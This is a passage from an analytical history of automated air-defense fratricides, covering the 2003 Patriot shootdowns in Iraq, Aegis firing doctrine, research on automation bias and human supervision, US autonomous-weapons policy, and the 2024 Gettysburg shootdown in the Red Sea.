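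Three people were in the van: a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training and two enlisted soldiers. Others were guarding the perimeter because an American sergeant had attacked a nearby base with a grenade that night. The battery also had no direct link to its battalion. The board says the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, while Scharre says the Army had given the crew an older model that could not exchange data with the battalion's newer one. Both accounts may be true. The lieutenant asked other Patriot units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, but their radars may not have been in a position to detect it.

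The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The British figure is probably more accurate, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the crew's statements and shared information with the American investigators. The difference matters greatly for judging the crew, because the board believed that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If they had a minute, they could have gathered evidence by waiting for even part of it, but they could have learned little in less than 10 seconds.

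Waiting was also dangerous, because a real missile might have destroyed the radar. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board considered this crew fully trained, but found that its training had focused on recognizing generic threats and had not sufficiently covered false alarms or threats specific to Iraq.

The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also cleared the crew, finding no negligence and attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications and IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who announced the board's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

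The airmen had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft. Planners might have chosen a different route if they had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and range. A crew whose IFF had failed was supposed to follow a set procedure, but could not do so without knowing of the failure. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that an outside controller check every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and that the cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure.

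### The F-16 and the new precautions

The next day an American F-16 flying south of Najaf fired an anti-radiation missile at a different Patriot unit. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter, and the pilot attacked the radar in response. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi. The missile knocked out the radar but hurt nobody.

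The Army then ordered units to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, and commanders had them keep their launchers in standby. In standby, a battery could track targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before the system engaged.

Under the precautions, somebody had to bring the launchers to ready and somebody had to approve the shot before a battery could fire at an anti-radiation missile. But batteries could stay in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. If the computer was already tracking a ballistic missile, a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher became ready, without anyone approving the shot.

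### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot unit on the road to Baghdad picked up a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. Scharre thinks interference from another Patriot radar probably created the track. Batteries normally spread out to cover an area, but these had lined up along the highway to support the advance, so their radars may have overlapped.

The tactical director, the officer directing several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted the batteries ready to fire, but not to fire yet. The director either did not know or forgot in the rush that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired two missiles.

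These were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it. Near the expected interception point, a PAC-3 switches on its own seeker to find the target. There was no ballistic missile, but a Navy F/A-18 was close by. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, saw the missiles, reported them by radio and tried to evade them, but both hit the jet and killed him.

According to Scharre, White's IFF was working, and the Patriot radar showed his jet as an aircraft. Earlier accounts, including Hawley's from 2007, say that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the computer mistook interference for a missile, and Scharre says the same. If they are right, better IFF would not have saved White, because the seekers locked on to his jet anyway.

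The tactical director confused the system's modes, as had happened on the carrier *Saratoga*. The batteries were in almost the same state as Captain Galluch's simulated Aegis ship in Auto-Special with its key at red, but Galluch's team knew that unlocking would launch missiles within seconds. On the road to Baghdad, the lock had been improvised recently, and the order that released it sounded like a routine preparation.

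Switching the batteries to semi-automatic before readying the launchers would have been safer. Somebody would then have had to approve the shot, which would have exposed the misunderstanding about the order. But the operator would still have seen what looked like a ballistic missile heading for American troops, and might well have approved the shot.

An Army board recommended officially reprimanding the tactical director for not destroying the missiles in flight, arguing that enough evidence was available to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army taught them and may not have known for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. Scharre writes that nobody was found at fault in either shootdown, which seems inconsistent with the recommended reprimand.

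### Two out of eleven, or three out of twelve

Sources give different fratricide rates. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, of which nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. Scharre counts three fratricides in 12 engagements, or 25 percent, because he includes the F-16's attack on the Patriot radar. No Patriot missile was involved in that incident, so Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often Patriot shots hit friendly aircraft, while Scharre's covers fratricides by both Patriot units and friendly aircraft.

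The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and that up to 62 Patriot units were deployed, so Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Errors were extremely rare relative to that number. The two lost aircraft amount to one in about 20,500 sorties.

Both descriptions are accurate, because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. Suppose that a system recognizes every real missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. These figures are invented, but they show the effect of the ratio:

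| Situation | Real missiles reported | False missiles reported | Share of reports that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41,000 friendly flights, 9 missiles | 9 | about 4 | 31% |
| 41,000 friendly flights, 900 missiles | 900 | about 4 | 0.5% |

The equipment is equally accurate in both rows. In the heavy attack the designers had prepared for, a crew that trusted every report would almost always be right, but in a war like the one in 2003, almost a third of its shots would be at friendly aircraft. A crew therefore needs to know what else is in the sky to decide how far to trust the computer.

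This arithmetic supports the board's criticism of the Army's use of Patriot. The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks but not to conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many exercises had shown the same weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. It wanted additional protection, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft. The board found that the services' air defense systems did not share information nearly as well as people assumed. A battery could be "very much alone", since its closest connection was to its battalion and even that link was sometimes weak.

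The board still judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. According to Scharre, the battery that shot down the Tornado was responsible for 45 percent of the successes, which would be four of the nine.

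### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert when their work consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane also worried about the operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and colleagues spent that summer and fall reading the investigators' reports, interviewing people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train.

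Hawley traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. The designers had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without working out whether people could do it. Tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully correct the problem, and knowledge of it did not reach the training courses. The developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes but never tested whether they could.

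The Army encouraged crews to trust the system without question. Its own board of inquiry criticized the training for "rote drills" that did not exercise judgment, and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Soldiers practiced a battle much as they practiced setting up the equipment, by repeating a fixed sequence until they got it right. Units also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

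Hawley saw the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. He later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". If the operator always agrees with the computer, the computer's output determines whether the weapon fires, even though the Army can truthfully report that a person is in control.

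The British board and the Defense Science Board, like Hawley, criticized the habit of trusting the system. Hawley had a reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right, because the Army had ignored his warning. But he also criticized his own profession. He looked through some 20 years of reports by Army specialists in human performance and found that they had discussed controls, displays and symbols but missed the larger problems of supervision and expertise.

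His diagnosis fits the Army's general practices better than it fits the two decisions. The lieutenant who approved the shot at the Tornado looked for other evidence, by IFF and by radio, but found none. The tactical director had not yet decided to fire at anything. The Army's excessive trust mattered more before those decisions. The Army had not taught crews about known misclassifications, so the lieutenant had little reason to suspect one. It was also comfortable with automatic mode, so it left the batteries in that mode even after the first shootdown.

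Poor design was also part of the problem. *Machine Failing* cites Hawley as saying that one of Patriot's early interfaces was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much on it. More training would help a crew cope with such a panel, but replacing it would make more sense.

### The Air Force takes back the authority to fire

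During the war, an American-led air operations center in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defense, while the ground commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriot units. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the units from firing, even in self-defense, without specific approval from its controlling authority.

This reversed command by negation, since a battery now had to hold fire unless its superiors gave permission. The new rule would probably have saved the Tornado, because the air operations center was better placed than an isolated battery to know about returning aircraft. However, it also applied to ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. If the request and the reply each passed through the battalion, and each of the four messages took five seconds, the messages alone would take 20 seconds, plus any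 time the Air Force needed to decide.

In Hawley's view, the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The Air Force had accepted a gap in the troops' missile defense to protect its pilots. That gap was never tested, because no more ballistic missiles came, and Patriot fired no more missiles in the invasion. The choice may have been right with thousands of friendly flights and few enemy missiles still threatening the troops, but it would have been very bad at the start of a heavy bombardment.

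The Air Force could have imposed a narrower restriction, requiring its own approval for self-defense shots but letting batteries engage ballistic missiles in semi-automatic mode. That would have prevented another unintended launch, though not a deliberate shot at a false track. Commanders who had just lost three people in 11 days may not have trusted the batteries even that much. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

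### Patriot and Aegis compared

Scharre contrasts the Army's use of Patriot in 2003 with the Navy's use of Aegis on several points.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis, as Galluch described it |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules for firing | The system's designers, years earlier | Each ship's doctrine review board, with the captain's approval |
| What the crew can change | The mode for some kinds of threat | The rules themselves and the setting for each rule |
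| Who may activate automatic firing | The operators, within orders from above | The captain, or a TAO with the captain's written authority |
| Experience of the decision-maker | A second lieutenant fresh out of training | A captain with 18 years' service, including three earlier Aegis ships |
| Usual state | Sometimes automatic for ballistic missiles | No weapons doctrine active |

The most important difference is probably who writes the rules. An officer who has helped write a rule, argued about its limits and watched it run with the firing circuit disabled is likely to know what it will do. Patriot crews had to learn how rules written by others would behave, and their training covered little of this. The British board, for example, complained that Patriot's missile criteria were too broad. A review board preparing for Iraq could have narrowed them to fit Iraqi weapons, but a Patriot crew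 had no comparable way to do so.

Comparing the two officers' experience is less fair. The lieutenant approved one shot, whereas Galluch was describing who activates a whole set of rules. Galluch also ran the Navy's Aegis school, so he was not a typical officer. The Army could not have put someone with 18 years' service in each of 40 control vans around the clock, and a cruiser has far more people on watch than the three in the lieutenant's van. Experience also doesn't guarantee the right decision, as the *Vincennes* showed.

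*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also compares the two systems. It describes the Army's approach as a bias toward the system and the Navy's as a bias toward the human, and concludes that organizations can use the same technology very differently depending on their procedures, training and certification. It recommends that organizations review these whenever the technology changes. The Army did not do this when it changed Patriot from a defense against aircraft into one mainly against ballistic missiles.

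But Aegis let its crews write rules and Patriot did not, so better training alone could not have made a Patriot battery work like an Aegis ship. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the Navy's culture from that of its equipment. Kahn and colleagues also note that a bias toward the human can be dangerous, and they treat Aegis as a case in which bias against the automation caused harm. On the *Vincennes*, the people in the room had the airliner's altitude wrong even though the computer's figure was correct.

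After 2003 the Army borrowed part of the naval arrangement by trying out a fire coordination center in the battalion's command post. Hawley likens the center to the CIC of an Aegis cruiser. The Army no longer considered two people in a van enough to decide when to fire, so it wanted to move that decision to a larger team with a better picture of the air. It tested the center together with new Patriot software meant to fix problems from the war. The soldiers had not reached the intended standard before the test began, and simulated fratricides like those of 2003 were still far too frequent.

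By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had added oversight of firing decisions and was using cases like those from Iraq to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But it had not made the training much longer, and Hawley wrote that operators were still moving on to other jobs before they became really proficient.

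## What the accidents were taken to show, 2004–2024

The Army tested a fire coordination center in the hope that a better team could prevent another Patriot fratricide. Other people who studied the accidents doubted this. Some thought that systems like Aegis and Patriot would occasionally fail whoever operated them. Others thought that the people who bought and built the software had made the important mistakes years earlier. Each explanation calls for spending money on something different.

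### Three explanations

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the most pessimistic explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, whatever the crew does. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to stop a small fault from spreading. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are common.

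Perrow did not expect better management to solve the problem. As Ding summarizes the dilemma in *Machine Failing*, a tightly coupled system needs central authority because a mishap can grow before anyone has time to consult, but a complex system needs local decisions by people who understand what is happening. Aegis doctrine statements are meant to provide both, since the captain sets the rule beforehand and the watch team monitors how it works in practice. A follower of Perrow could object that the dangerous combination of events will be one the captain did not foresee.

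The loss of the F/A-18 fits this explanation well, because a false track, an improvised lock and an ambiguous order combined in a way that nobody had planned. Perrow's remedy is to simplify such systems, add slack, and give up technologies whose worst accidents would be intolerable. A captain who keeps weapons doctrine inactive and the firing key at red adds slack in this sense.

Perrow gives no date for "sooner or later," so a decade without an accident does not refute him. It would count against him if a fleet used automatic firing heavily for many years in crowded airspace without an accident. A single accident is easier to judge. If somebody already knew about the fault and how to correct it, the accident did not come from an unforeseeable combination of failures. Ding makes this objection about the Tornado, since tests had already exposed the misclassification. Pilots were also afraid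 to fly near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and other organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of these "high reliability organizations" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). People in them treat small errors as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch front-line work closely, practice recovering from trouble, and let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers' answer to Perrow's dilemma is that authority stays centralized in routine work and passes to the expert when something goes wrong.

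In *Army of None*, Scharre counted the Navy's Aegis community among high-reliability organizations, though he did not think that good habits could eliminate the risk. These organizations rely on experience, realistic drills, honest reporting of near misses, and encouraging people to challenge decisions. Such habits might have helped in 1988, before the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, when the captain of the *Sides* doubted that the aircraft was a threat but did not say so.

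An organization that clearly had the right habits and still had accidents as often as others would be evidence against this theory. Somebody has to assess the habits before the accident, because afterwards it is always possible to find that the crew was not wary enough. Scharre's judgment of the Aegis community is useful because he published it in 2018, six years before the *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter.

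Ding has two other doubts. The first is that much of the research on military high reliability concerns flying outside combat, where safety conflicts less with other goals. The second is that an experienced officer's workaround made an accident more likely in 2017, when the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The destroyer's captain was used to running the computerized steering system in backup mode, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions during sea trials. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards and let sailors at different stations take control of the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. High reliability researchers usually count an experienced operator's freedom to bypass a procedure as a strength. They could fairly reply that a wary organization would have asked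 why a captain was avoiding the normal mode.

Ding's own explanation concerns how the military buys software. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, officials write a specification, a contractor builds to it, and the people who will use the system see it only near the end, when changes are expensive. The Pentagon standard that governed Aegis software restricted how designers and users could work together to revise the specification. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage. Investigators rarely look back that far. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page Fogarty report on the *Vincennes* and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis.

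Ding therefore wants contractors to develop software in short cycles, with operators involved from the start. The evidence for this approach comes from the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. Kessel Run, the Air Force's own software unit, had worked closely with users to build the tool that planned the flights. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team made several repairs within 12 hours while talking with users. The military directed 2,627 flights over the 17-day operation. The evidence is encouraging but limited, as Ding acknowledges, because the operation was short and a failure of the tool could not have caused a missile launch.

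Ding's argument would be weaker if systems built in this way had accidents as often as the older ones, or if crews with the same software had very different records. There is already some evidence that crews' records differed. The other Aegis cruisers of 1988 also lacked an arrow to show whether an aircraft was climbing, but only the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. Poor design can explain why the mistake was easy to make, but not why that crew made it. Ding's three accidents also can't show that the waterfall method is worse than the alternative, because the military was using that method for nearly everything.

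The theories overlap, and Ding argues that bad procurement can produce a needlessly complex system. His explanation seems most convincing for the Tornado, while Perrow's suits the F/A-18 better. The silence of the *Sides* is a failure of the kind Weick and Sutcliffe describe, which no software engineer could have prevented.

### How well people supervise a machine

Whichever explanation is right, somebody on an Aegis ship or in a Patriot van still has to watch the computer and step in when needed. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the central difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they don't know how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to handle these after long periods of doing little, with skills that have faded from disuse.

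Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. An officer watching Auto-Special is in this position. The officer may see at a glance that the computer has chosen an aircraft at 13,000 feet, but not that somebody gave the track the wrong identity.

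*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, describes experiments on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. In the main experiment, 24 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system consistently handled 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some participants and 9 of every 16 for others. For the rest, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

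People whose system performed steadily caught 33 percent of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82 percent for people whose system's performance varied. In a second experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, people caught most of the missed malfunctions with either system.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a system that always handles 14 of 16 malfunctions (87.5 percent) and a person who catches a third of the rest together deal with about 92 percent. The varying system handled only 72 percent on average, but a person who catches 82 percent of the rest brings the total to about 95 percent. The less reliable system had the better combined result because its supervisor was more attentive. The participants were not trained crews, and nobody would deliberately make a missile system unreliable. But the experiment suggests that a supervisor is least likely to catch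 an error when the system has been working steadily and there is other work to do, conditions fairly similar to those in a CIC during a gun battle.

A supervisor who notices a problem still needs time to understand it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from a computer. When the computer failed, people who had relied on it took longer to make their next decision than people who had worked by hand. They also understood the situation less well, and Endsley and Kiris thought this was because people relying on the computer had received information passively instead of working with it.

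In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) measured how long people need to understand traffic they have not been watching. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips each of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and estimated their relative speeds. Position errors stopped shrinking when clips lasted about 7 to 12 seconds, but speed errors were still shrinking at 20 seconds. People could therefore learn where the cars were well before they knew how they were moving. Similarly, the crew of the *Vincennes* knew where the airliner was but not that it was climbing.

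The advocacy group ARI cites this driving study in a 2026 proposal that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI reads the research as showing that people can't form even a minimal understanding in under three seconds and gain little after seven. The seven-second figure seems optimistic, because the drivers were still improving their estimates of speed at 20 seconds. ARI presents five seconds as the lowest defensible figure rather than a good one. Its proposal also excludes defensive systems that must act without delay, so it would probably not cover a ship using Auto-Special against cruise missiles.

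Few experiments directly compare approving a machine's actions with vetoing them, but Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper did so in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked under three arrangements: manual control, a computer that acted only after they consented, and a computer that acted unless they objected. The computer's advice was always right for half the participants and right 95 percent of the time for the others, and the researchers did not tell them which. Requiring consent had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and the veto.

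Twelve people is a small sample, and a missile crew has less time than a drone operator. ARI also argues that operators under time pressure approve rather than decide, and that a human on the loop becomes a rubber stamp. But requiring approval gives even an inattentive crew one more chance to notice a problem before the computer fires. That makes approval the safer choice against a slow target, though the ship may not survive the delay if it faces several fast missiles.

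Hawley wrote in 2017 that his decades with Patriot had left him less optimistic about automated weapons. He thought the technology might be the easiest part to get right, and that preparing people to supervise it was often the hardest.

### The warship arrangement in American policy

Pentagon policy treats the defense of a ship against a sudden attack as a special case. Scharre's group drafted the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator must select an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class of targets.

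By these definitions, Aegis is semi-autonomous in Auto SM mode and autonomous in Auto-Special. A captain who approves a doctrine statement covering any low, fast, unidentified track has chosen only a class of targets, so under the directive the computer selects the target.

Auto-Special is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, a subclass whose designers must give operators the ability to intervene and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is equivalent to the rule that the time to notice, decide and act must be shorter than the time to harm. The definition covers what designers must provide, but it includes no time limit in seconds and no required success rate for a tired crew.

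Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon exempts operator-supervised weapons used for local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they fire only at "materiel targets". The exemption covers the defense of staffed installations and of vehicles, ships or aircraft with people on board. These weapons skip only the senior review, so they must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" and pass realistic tests. They must also show operators clearly which actions are theirs and which the system will take, information that the tactical director near Baghdad needed in 2003.

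The exemption has grown since 2012, when it covered only weapons installed at the site or on board the craft they were defending and ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version also covers networked defenses, in which the weapon may be away from what it defends. It replaces the rule against selecting humans with the phrase "materiel targets", which probably still includes piloted aircraft, since armed forces ordinarily count aircraft as materiel.

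A new exemption for defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels omits the condition that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. The omission is hard to justify by the original reasoning that a crew under missile attack may die while waiting for someone to approve a shot, since a drone boat has no crew.

Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the drafters removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. This matters less than it might seem, because the drafters also defined an operator as a person.

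The policy became less settled in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The directive seems to have stayed in force, because on 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego feared a hurried revision would lead to friendly fire. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one.

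Congress has meanwhile begun to put parts of the policy into law. Senior officials can request a waiver of the review for an urgent military need, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of such waivers. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a later defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests, but it does not explain in detail what human judgment would involve.

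### Who takes the blame

Critics of human supervision suspect that the supervisor's main function is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the moral and legal responsibility can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system's reputation.

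Some of the military cases fit Elish's argument. After the *McCain* collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but, by Ding's account, did not hold anyone accountable for developing the steering software. The reprimand an Army board recommended after the F/A-18 shootdown also fits, since the tactical director would have had only seconds to stop the missiles. The *Vincennes* fits less well, because the Department of Defense cleared Captain Rogers, so the argument cannot be used to predict what every inquiry will do. Still, clearing the captain did not lead anyone to examine the company that designed the displays.

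Defenders of human supervision reply that accountability needs a named commander who can really control the system. By naval tradition, a captain who delegates authority remains responsible for the result. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, ties human responsibility to the power to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a system's use of force. NATO has also adopted the principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" to military AI, according to a comparison of allied standards in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal.

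This reply is much stronger for an Aegis captain, who can change a firing rule or leave it inactive, than for the lieutenant whose Patriot battery shot down the Tornado. A captain with those powers can fairly be held responsible for the rule. The lieutenant's only power was to refuse to fire, so it would be unfair to blame the lieutenant for the whole accident just because a person had to approve the shot.

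The captain did not design the displays or decide how Aegis processes a transponder reply, and somebody else should answer for those. The three senior officials would have to approve a new autonomous weapon personally, but ship defense systems like Aegis are exempt from that requirement. Ordinary procurement approvals still apply, but the captain may be the most senior person to have approved what the computer will fire on.

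## Red Sea combat and the Gettysburg shootdown, 2023–2026

In October 2023 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began launching missiles and drones over the Red Sea, and American destroyers began shooting them down. Aegis crews soon saw more combat than in the system's entire earlier history. On 22 December 2024 the Aegis crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter and narrowly missed another.

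### Months on alert

American warships had spent the two decades since the invasion of Iraq mainly supporting strikes on land. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that the Red Sea was different because a crew was under high stress from the moment it entered the area until it left. Captain Galluch had been comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with weapons doctrine ready but inactive. That policy is much harder to maintain when an attack could come any day.

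The same officer thought missiles were an easier problem than drones, because a fast object coming out of Yemen is a missile, while the Houthis' drones fly like airplanes, and "airplanes can be good or bad". A drone can also appear at the same bearing and distance as a returning fighter, but lower. According to a former destroyer captain, the radar or the watch team may then swap the two tracks.

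To limit false tracks, crews have to adjust the radar to the sand and temperature at the ship's exact location, then remove the remaining clutter. The former captain warned that a crew can get so used to dropping clutter that it drops the track of a real missile. But a crew that hesitates to drop anything has more unknown tracks to work through and less attention for each. The ships' systems also went down regularly, and sailors changed jobs so often that the captain called it "a miracle" to keep one team together from basic training through deployment.

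The results were still good. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, said that in about a year these ships had fought far more engagements than the Navy had in the previous 50 years, and were "by and large handling those correctly". According to Air Force Times, a chart in the Navy's later investigation listed more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack its forces. Officials told TWZ that over 30 surface warships had taken part in the fighting. As of early January 2025, the Houthis had not hit any of them, which the former destroyer captain attributed partly to luck.

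Business Insider reports that in February 2024 a German warship mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, and that the missiles failed to reach it only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

The Navy does not seem to have said how often crews in the Red Sea let the computer fire by itself. Ziezulewicz describes watchstanders who flag incoming missiles and approve firing orders, but does not discuss the Aegis settings. The good record is therefore not evidence for or against automatic firing.

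### A cruiser apart from its carrier

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was in charge of air defense for the strike group of the carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which included the carrier and the ships and aircraft that accompanied it. The cruiser's crew therefore had to track the carrier's own aircraft as well as the enemy's. The ship had the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

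The *Gettysburg* had little practice at the job with this carrier. Investigators found that the cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refueling ships on the East Coast had also cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that two days left no time to discover that something did not work and try something else. The *Truman* entered the Red Sea in mid-December, and the *Gettysburg* rejoined it there on 18 December.

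The two main systems for recognizing friendly aircraft, the Link 16 data link and identification friend or foe (IFF), had been failing for weeks. Ships and aircraft use Link 16 to share tracks, and each aircraft broadcasts its own position and identity on it. Old IFF replies stayed on the screens, some encrypted replies never appeared, and others did not match their tracks. According to Air Force Times, the strike group left the IFF failures essentially unaddressed.

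On the evening of 21 December the *Truman* launched its first strikes on Yemen. The crew of the *Gettysburg* had not helped to plan them, and members of the CIC team did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would leave and return. The air wing's briefing on air defense had not reached every unit. The Houthis responded sooner than anyone expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships against drones and missiles. The change surprised the *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. He therefore had some warning, hours or minutes before the shooting, that the aircraft were no longer following the plan.

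### What the crew could see

The *Gettysburg* fired its two missiles at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time (2:25 and 2:26 a.m. in Yemen). Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and had come back a little over two hours before the launches. A helicopter had just landed on the cruiser, and the crew had reduced the SPY-1 radar's coverage during the landing. The radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar.

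The watch in the CIC had also changed while the jets were returning. The new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). Observers on the cruiser believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, but two F/A-18s, one of them fitted out as a tanker, were still approaching the carrier. The CIC team labeled them "unknown" and mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

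That was a more natural mistake than it may sound. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones during the attack, an official says in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, so the crew had reason to expect more. And a track that doesn't answer IFF means something quite different when the IFF is broken. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are ten friendly jets in the area for every missile:

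| State of the ship's IFF | Friendly replies it fails to show | Silent friendly jets for each missile | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 in 50 | 0.2 | 83% |
| Faulty | 1 in 2 | 5 | 17% |

An operator who believes the first row applies can reasonably suspect a missile, while one who knows the second row applies should assume the contact is friendly and look for other evidence. The screen looks the same in both cases, so a sentence at the change of watch saying which row applied might have helped more than any amount of care afterwards.

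The wrong label also made the decision seem more urgent. A crew that takes a track for a sea-skimming missile just over the horizon believes it has about 84 seconds to respond, but it may have several minutes to check the same track if it treats it as an unidentified aircraft. Investigators still found that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Speed may have been part of that information, since a jet about to land flies far slower than a cruise missile.

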